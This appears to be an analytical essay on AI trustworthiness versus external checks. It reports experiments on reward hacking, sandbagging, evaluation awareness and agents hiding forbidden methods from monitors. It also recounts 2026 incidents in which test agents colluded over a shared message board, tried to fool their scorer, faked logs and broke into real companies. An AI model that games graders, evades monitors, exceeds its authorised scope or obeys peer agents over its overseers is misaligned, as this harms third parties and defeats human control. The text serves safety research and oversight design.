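Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated false answers about safety, or very large errors, which a random Predictor is very unlikely to produce. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure either number in a real system. C could be large if some feature that makes a Predictor accurate also tended to make it dangerous.

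The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or misuse by people. Bengio and colleagues say what the labelling process must achieve but don't provide a finished method. People would also have to trust the surrounding code, whoever collected and labelled the data, and whoever chose the Predictor's starting assumptions, because a biased choice could steer its answers.

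That code sometimes has to choose between predictions that can affect the outcome. If a prediction that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, the bank may fail as a result. A prediction that it will survive might be just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to explicit rules that people can audit, but somebody has to write those rules.

The Scientist AI has no good will, but it is designed to give answers people can trust. The proposal therefore replaces untrusted agents with a different kind of trustworthy component. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

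### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think testing can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
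- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check. It shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system designs the software for an insulin pump. The world model describes how blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin. The specification requires the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in 100,000 per day. The verifier must show that the software meets this limit for every patient and meal the model covers. If it succeeds, nobody needs to know why the AI chose that design. Similarly, anyone can check two factors of a number by multiplying them, without trusting the person who supplied them.

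The proof is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model leaves out how kidney disease changes the effect of insulin, the software could harm patients with that disease even though the proof is correct. If the specification covers only low blood sugar, the software could satisfy it by never giving insulin. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a good specification is hard to write, and suggest using several or a whole range of them. They also say that the specification should reflect limits on risk that society has chosen, ideally through collective deliberation. Such a specification is still a proxy, so people have to trust those who write it to notice what is missing. They must also rely on the verifier, and on the pump's hardware behaving as modeled.

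The world model is harder to build for an AI agent that deals with people than for a device with a limited number of effects, such as an insulin pump. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, or to err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. A support assistant's replies can change what customers believe, buy and tell their friends, and nobody has an accurate mathematical model of those effects.

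The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced a change of direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. It cancelled the part of the programme meant to support a general-purpose workflow for gatekeepers, and put more effort into mathematical tools that other AI systems could use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In these fields, engineers can often state precisely what a program or chip should do. The change postpones the harder test of whether a general gatekeeper can be built.

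### Why keep the system that needs guarding?

Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI to guard AI agents by blocking actions it predicts would be harmful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could easily get around it. Ball and colleagues think a guard that capable would make the agent redundant. They also question the plan to have one Scientist AI check experiments that another proposes, since it is unclear why trustworthy Scientist AIs would need to check each other.

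The best reply is that judging a plan is different from finding one. Suppose the city's agent searches through a million designs for a flood barrier and submits the ten best. If the guard takes an hour per design, it can assess those ten in ten hours, but all million would take it 114 years. So the guard could understand barriers as well as the agent does and still be unable to replace it. One Scientist AI might also catch another's honest mistakes, if they don't share blind spots.

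This reply is weaker for tasks where judging a plan takes as much work as finding one. If nobody can tell whether an action is harmful without taking it, the guard could block it and forgo any benefit, or people could try it on a small scale if the results were reversible.

The objection also has some force because a good judge of plans can become an agent. Somebody could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and have a program carry out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns about this, but also suggests that people who want stronger guarantees about an agent might start by turning a Scientist AI into one, with its guardrails in place. If that worked well and cheaply, the untrusted agent would be redundant. The guard would then be useful mainly because companies were using less trustworthy agents anyway. Some researchers study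 how companies could deploy possibly misaligned models without relying on the models' motives.

### How institutions cope with untrustworthy people

Drexler compares his architecture to human organisations, which already achieve things that no individual could. Aviation is an encouraging example. Open Knowledge, which campaigns for open data, points out that nobody talks about a "trustworthy plane". People ask whether a plane is safe and complies with the rules, and they trust pilot training, oversight of aircraft design and safety law.

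Aviation agencies generally accept planes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has certified, because they trust its oversight. That trust broke down after the scandal over Boeing's 737 MAX, and agencies around the world asked to certify the plane again themselves. Passengers don't need to trust every engineer, but the system works badly when regulators can't trust one another.

Aviation keeps catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that risk estimates for AI are still far from that precise. Planes are also easier to inspect than a capable AI might be, because they can't recognise an inspection and behave better during it. And engineers could learn from past failures, whereas people might not get a second chance after losing control of AI. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges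 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

Auditors and bureaucracies deal with people who try to deceive them. Many firms have one clerk approve invoices and another pay them, so that a thief needs an accomplice. If 5 per cent of clerks would steal if they could, and the firm pairs clerks at random, both are dishonest in about one pair in 400. If 60 per cent would steal, both are dishonest in 36 per cent of pairs. The safeguard therefore doesn't depend on any particular clerk being honest, as long as honest clerks are fairly common.

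Rivalry can make up for some dishonesty. An ambitious clerk may report a colleague's fraud to get promoted, and Drexler hopes to make AI systems compete in a similar way. But if two systems are copies of one model, we can't count on one being honest when the other isn't.

Institutions also have trouble controlling their most powerful members. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares reward hacking to companies using teams of lawyers to find loopholes in the law, and notes that a company may also try to influence the law itself. Dividing up the work also doesn't make its purpose good, so Drexler's architecture could serve harmful goals as well as good ones. A secret police force, for example, can have separate planners, clerks and auditors, and may persecute people more efficiently as a result.

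### Where the trust goes

All three designs reduce how much people have to trust the most capable AI systems, but each still relies on something people can't fully check. Guaranteed safe AI relies on the verifier, the world model and the specification. The Scientist AI relies on its Predictor and on the people who prepare its data. Drexler's architecture relies on differences between AI systems and on the people who choose and oversee the plans.

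Moving trust in this way is useful if the part that must now be trusted is easier to check. A proof checker can be short enough for several teams to inspect, and it has no discretion. People rely on it much as they rely on an alarm clock, so this part of the design needs very little trust in the full sense. That may be enough for tasks like the refunds that an ordinary program can confirm from order records.

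The specification is harder to check, because no proof can show that it includes everything people care about. People can debate it in advance and correct any mistakes they find, which they can't easily do with an AI model's motives. But a good specification still depends on the judgement of the people who write it, who may ask AI systems for help.

Human overseers have the most discretion, so they need to be trustworthy in the ordinary sense. Voters can remove a city council, and people have long experience of judging one another's honesty. But the council may understand the flood plan mainly through its AI advisers. If one adviser predicts the barrier will fail and nine rate it safe, the council must decide which to believe. Drexler's design requires at least one adviser to find the fault, report it, and give the council evidence its members can understand. That adviser doesn't need good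 motives, since a rival might expose the fault to win the contract.

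## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can test whether an AI adviser would report the fault in a flood plan, and whether its rivals would all miss the fault for the same reason. They can also test whether a system that learns to exploit a flawed proxy becomes an agent that works against its principal, as the case for trustworthy AI suggests.

### An early experiment on divided loyalty

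*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shop for a customer who wanted an electric car. The model had instructions to act in the customer's best interests but also to maximise an oil company's profits, and it could buy a Tesla or a petrol-driven Porsche. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because much newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

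GPT-4 bought the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5 bought it about two-thirds of the time when the oil company would read its explanation, and almost never otherwise. In another version, the model represented OpenAI, and the customer asked to rent a Nazi propaganda film but said a romantic comedy would do. Both models always chose the comedy. Many people would approve of that choice, so overriding a customer isn't always a failure of alignment.

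Because Phelps and Ranson wrote the conflict into the instructions, their 960 trials show how two models handled divided loyalties, but not whether training can create a conflict that nobody intended.

### Does cheating on tests spread?

In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that models trained this way later pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training rewarded only the cheating.

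In a technique called inoculation prompting, researchers describe cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The models still cheated when this was done, but they did not become misaligned more widely. Similarly, a locksmith who breaks into houses to test the locks for their owners learns much the same skills as a burglar, but has no reason to take up fraud.

This result complicates the first steps of the case for trustworthy AI. The reward was equally flawed with and without the extra instructions, and the models exploited it in both cases, but only one version led to a wider conflict with the developers. A failed proxy can produce a disloyal agent, but whether it does also depends on something other than the failure.

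Anthropic used its own models and training methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the effect depended on them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It used four models whose weights anyone can download. The models usually learned to cheat, but they showed wider misconduct much less consistently. The table shows results for two Olmo 3 models that had learned about the cheats from invented documents.

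| | Olmo 7B, run 1 | Olmo 7B, run 2 | Olmo 32B, run 1 | Olmo 32B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framed a colleague | 65% | 39% | 25% | 15% |
| Tried to disrupt a monitor | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Average over six tests | 12.8% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

In the first test, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a legal violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. In the second, the model learns that the company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI and has information it could use for blackmail.

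The test with the 65 per cent figure accounts for about five-sixths of the model's average. Over the other five tests, the average was about 2.4 per cent. Golechha and colleagues also trained a version of this model on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. It drifted slightly towards misconduct as well, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. The results for inoculation prompting were also unclear. In one set of six runs, the worst scores on these two tests came from models with inoculation prompts, but that could be chance because each version of the instructions was run only once.

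Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and it soon cheated almost every time. Over five runs, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct. Models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes scored lower. With an inoculation prompt, the model still cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

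In at least one other experiment, two open models discovered a wide variety of programming cheats during training and then cheated more often on some new tasks. But they showed essentially no other misconduct, even when the instructions called cheating evil. Nobody yet knows why the results differ. The difference may come from the choice of model, the variety of cheats, or whether the model had read about cheating beforehand.

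Cheating spreads to new tasks differently in different models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on one set of cheats, then tested them on tasks that allowed different ones. After this training, Qwen models used the new cheats more often only when asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

These experiments support only part of the argument from proxies to trust. They show that a flaw in one narrow set of tasks can affect unrelated behavior, so developers can't judge the danger from the size of the original flaw. But the damage isn't inevitable, and some remedies are ordinary engineering, such as fixing the tests or changing the instructions. Those remedies also need checking. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

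### Models that try to please the grader

A model can also pursue a proxy without any malice. The support assistant might come to want whatever its grader rewards, and be helpful only when the grader rewards help. To look for this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented news articles and textbooks. Copy A read that graders reward one style of programming while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. Copy B read the reverse. The researchers then measured

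grader gap = share of A's programs in the first style − share of B's programs in the first style

If copy A uses the first style 80 per cent of the time and copy B uses it 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap is in the leadership's favour. A single copy wouldn't be enough, because repeated mentions of a style in the documents may by themselves make the model use it more.

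Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, versions saved at different points while it was being trained for ability and before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, but the model showed little preference among the user, OpenAI's leadership and the law. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a similar trend, in which a model relied more on hints about reward and less on direct instructions as this kind of training continued.

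Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. Whether the model believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task affected the late checkpoint's honesty far more than the early one's.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two open models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap on a style question had risen from 33 points to 86 in one model, and much less in the other, which seemed to have learned cheating less thoroughly. The method also correctly identified whether a model had been trained to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership.

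This is good evidence for LaCroix's worry that a model trained on a proxy may adopt it as its goal. It doesn't show how strongly the released o3 had this tendency, because every o3 checkpoint in the study predated safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval is less dangerous in one way than a model that seeks power, since people can influence it as long as they control the grades. It is like the self-interested agent in the economic models, who behaves well when the principal can detect and punish misconduct. Problems arise when the grade is wrong or the model predicts that nobody is grading.

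### Can developers train a model to be honest?

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that training models not to act covertly made them do so less often. A later result shows why such a fall is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares a late checkpoint of o3, from before safety training, with the released model. In one test, the model records readings above a required limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. The misconduct rate fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of runs in which the model reasoned in writing about how someone might monitor or grade it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent.

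The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down. The results went the other way in another test, where the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its developer from deploying it. The late checkpoint deliberately did badly in 1.7 per cent of runs, and the released model did so in 10.8 per cent. Reasoning about oversight also rose, from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

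The same training for ability had made o3 more likely to notice tests. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which it wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The training included no alignment tests, and o3 never wrote this during ability tests. So evaluation awareness can grow as a by-product of making a model more capable.

Changing what a model says it believes may not change the model deeply enough either. Jose and Stastny wanted to protect a model from emergent misalignment before it learned to cheat, so they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The training seemed to work. The model spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates, and approved of its own cheating when shown it.

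But when the model then learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misconduct across four runs, all worse than any of the five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to teach the model a new link, between cheating and a particular ethical theory, the training shaped its later behaviour as they intended.

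The experiment used one model and a fairly small set of documents, and a developer who trained a model on far more material might succeed. Even so, this model's answers were consistent under pressure but were a poor guide to what it would learn next, which suggests that interviewing a model may not show whether it is trustworthy.

### Can AI systems do the repairs?

If developers can measure a fault, they can ask AI systems to look for a fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, each in a small open model. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results.

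The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and, when applied to larger models, generally held up. But reducing a fault is different from removing it. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each test as

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, so it is zero if any test shows no improvement. In two sets of runs on flattery, the full system closed about 23 and 29 per cent of the gap, so most of the fault remained.

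The agents also outperformed people, although the comparison favoured the agents. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. Only the agents could revise a method after seeing its results, and they took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Their final score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck.

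In a further experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit for all ten faults, close to the released model's 72 per cent. This is encouraging for Carlsmith's hope that AI agents will help align their successors. But Sonnet 5 chose data to raise scores on this same audit, so the result may exaggerate the improvement.

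All of this work requires a way to measure the fault. Many decisions in alignment research have no such measure, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong without one. AI systems doing the research might produce a convincing safety case with a serious mistake that neither they nor the people reviewing it can see, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then deploy a misaligned model, believing it was aligned.

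### Copies that report one another

The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues had other copies of Opus 4.8 read the agents' code and reasoning, and these monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

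Copies of a single model do sometimes expose one another, despite the worry that copies will share goals. But Chen and colleagues weren't testing for collusion. The monitors had no obvious reason to protect the cheats, and the cheats weren't trying very hard to hide. Nobody knows how many cheats escaped notice. If the monitors caught only half, the true rate of cheating was 4.9 per cent.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

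Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. The overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes, even though each makes fewer of them.

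*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two is r, then averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical squared error by

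(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging across three people with a correlation of 0.2 removes about 53 per cent of the error, while averaging across three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15 per cent.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. When fifteen models voted on questions about Colombian law, the vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

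For 98.4 per cent of the questions in that test, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer. This gives Drexler's design some support, because his city council needs only one adviser to spot the fault, provided that the adviser can prove it. A vote loses that advantage because it counts opinions without considering the reasons for them. An adviser that could point to the relevant article of the law might persuade the council even if the other fourteen disagreed. The experiment tested only voting, so it doesn't show how often this would work.

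Some of the agreement between models may also come from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. In these cases, the models agreed because the test was faulty.

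All of these studies measure unintentional mistakes on questions with known answers. They don't show what happens when a planner deliberately exploits its checkers' weaknesses.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The choice of test can also change how safe a model looks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had never gone beyond its authorised target in a cybersecurity test, while its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48 per cent of the time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement left out less flattering results from independent testers, which OpenAI included in the model's system card, a technical report. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities.

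Both results could be accurate, because a model may respect a boundary in one setting and ignore it in another. OpenAI's score of zero is good evidence about tasks like those in its test, but much weaker evidence about other tasks.

An unrequested attack doesn't necessarily mean that a model wants to cause harm, though it can harm the owners of the attacked systems either way. When an agent went out of bounds during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in July, the institute said the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given, SecurityBrief UK reports. The agent was much like the robot in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which ruins whatever its proxy objective leaves out.

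### Tests with nothing at stake

Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, and a model may detect that the company is simulated. Golechha and colleagues added lines to the instructions of models that had learned to cheat. Lines saying that the model was in an evaluation reduced misconduct more than lines telling it to behave well. They tested only two models and found small effects, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, tests that a model recognises as tests will tend to make it look safer than it is. Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is, because it might misbehave in a scenario that it treats as fiction but behave well in real life.

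Making tests harder to spot would help, but capable models are getting better at spotting them. Developers can also look for signs of the problem in real use. OpenAI found reasoning about graders or monitors in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of its staff's conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are low, but they include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

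Tests can also miss rare failures that would occur often in a widely used service. If one conversation in a million leads to a serious failure, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing none, yet a service with ten million conversations a day would have about ten failures a day. Some failures may also take time to develop. Chen and colleagues trained their models for about 30 minutes at a time and warn that harder problems may appear only when agents work for days.

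The stakes are the hardest part to reproduce because, as Carlsmith points out, nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take over. When a model fails a test with fictional stakes, developers learn that it will misbehave under at least some conditions and can start looking for the cause. When it passes, they learn much less about what it would do if it could really escape their control.

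## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Most safety tests involve only simulated companies, but Hugging Face is a real one. The incident seems to support the case for trustworthy AI, because the agents escaped their containment, but also the opposing case, because the containment had gaps that OpenAI could have closed.

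### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it and intended each to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible.

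The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the attackers obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems and copied some of its private code.

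The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag without solving the task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks their answers, would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flag, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier.

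Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes an employee who helped write the company's own account of the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

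### A failed proxy or a disloyal agent?

The incident was partly a proxy failure. OpenAI used the score to measure whether its models could exploit a particular flaw, but when a task is impossible, an agent can score only by cheating.

Agents also cheated during training. One was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat on the security test. That would fit the experiments in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks also cheated on others.

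But a better scorer would not have prevented the attack. The agents already believed the scorer checked for cheating, and they responded by trying to deceive it. To change their behaviour, OpenAI would have had to change what the models learned in training, give them tasks they could solve, or stop them from acting on their plans.

It was also an agency failure, because the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, so the contract covered this case. One agent noted that it had permission to attack only the test's own server, "not HF infra". Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that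 did.

The agents also began to serve one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, because the results would help the group. OpenAI described one case in which an agent paused because it thought it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. An employee who took orders from a stranger would be unreliable even if he meant no harm.

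A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators suggests what may be a simpler explanation, that each system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains the interest in the scorer well but the sacrifices less well, although many of the agents that made them thought they had already lost their own chance of a good score.

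The two kinds of failure are compatible. Flawed rewards in training may help explain why the agents were disposed to cheat. The agency failure was that they continued the attack after recognising that nobody had authorised it. The incident therefore supports the link between flawed rewards and disloyal agents better than a laboratory test could. But it doesn't show how much of the disloyalty came from those rewards, because OpenAI also trains its models to persist with hard tasks and to collaborate.

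### Agents that were nearly all alike

The conditions resembled those that Drexler expects to make collusion easier, since most of the agents ran on one model and could communicate freely and repeatedly. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that were using the message board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models.

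It is also striking that none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human. If each had independently had a 1-in-400 chance of doing so, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance that none did. Either each agent's chance was very low, or the agents' decisions were not independent. This matters for any design that relies on at least one member of a conspiracy to expose it.

But the incident is an imperfect test of such designs. Nobody had asked the agents to check one another, and some of them saw no way to contact a human. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 assigned to monitor other copies exposed some of those copies' cheating. A clear duty to report and an easy way to do it might have helped in July too.

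The agents also disagreed. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI says that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). So the agents had some scruples, but these rarely stopped the attack.

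The investigation also showed a risk of using checkers that resemble the systems they check. Because the records were long, Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. One agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The Sol agent that summarised this didn't make the deception clear. A second Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other attackers had approved the change. The investigators found no evidence that Sol was lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

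### Breaches found by Anthropic and the UK government

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and the earliest was in April. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of internet access, and told the organisations four days later.

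In the most serious case, a fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Opus 4.7 found the real company online and took it for the intended target. This looks more like a mistake than disloyalty. Even a well-meaning agent could make it, so good motives would not have prevented it without better judgement or a working barrier to the internet.

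The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. The UK AI Security Institute examined 122 runs with live internet access and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them, or about one run in twelve. That rate is much higher, but the two aren't directly comparable, because an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in and the agents worked under different conditions.

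These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often AI agents misbehave. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Companies can disclose only what they find, and they choose how much to say about it. Most of these cases come from tests of hacking ability, where developers ask for behaviour that they forbid elsewhere and often switch off safeguards. The results may be of little use for predicting how an agent that answers customers' questions would behave.

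The main accounts of the Hugging Face incident also come from interested parties, or from people who depended on them. OpenAI set the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and what the agents did after 13 July, when some went on to attack OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. But they also say that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

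### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

People who agree on the facts of these incidents can still read them in two ways. One reading is that containment failed, so the agents themselves need to be trustworthy. The other is that the containment was poor and better checks would have been enough.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in the same test, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, and rebuilding it erased the messages. Two days later, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that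 the company missed or failed to act on.

| What happened | If agents must be trustworthy | If better checks are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped again two days after the repair | Capable agents will keep finding flaws | The repair left them sharing a vulnerable service |
| Staff let the run continue after the June alert | People will misjudge some alerts | A strict rule for stopping runs would have helped |
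| OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards | A trustworthy agent would have behaved anyway | Nobody had tried the full set of checks |
| Agents wrote down that the attack was out of scope | Knowing the rules did not make them obey | A monitor could have read this and raised the alarm |

The strongest evidence for the second reading is OpenAI's claim that its currently deployed monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitors are AI systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests.

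This is plausible, because the agents wrote about their plans very openly. But OpenAI made the claim in late August, after it had expanded its monitoring and used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Monitors adjusted in this way will probably detect a repeat of the same incident, but may still miss a different one. An alert also has to lead to action, which didn't happen on 27 June.

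OpenAI also tested its models with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, and their tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to seven. Seven might still be too many, because a single agent found both the stolen Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's systems. The result also doesn't fit either reading well, because much of the improvement may have come from instructing the models to behave rather than from blocking them when they misbehaved.

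The agents' behaviour when they thought they were being watched gives some support to the first reading. They expected the scorer to look for cheating, and many tried to falsify the evidence. In the simplest economic model, a higher chance of detection would instead make a selfish agent comply. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, though all the examples they saw were small trials. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the investigators were reading different records.

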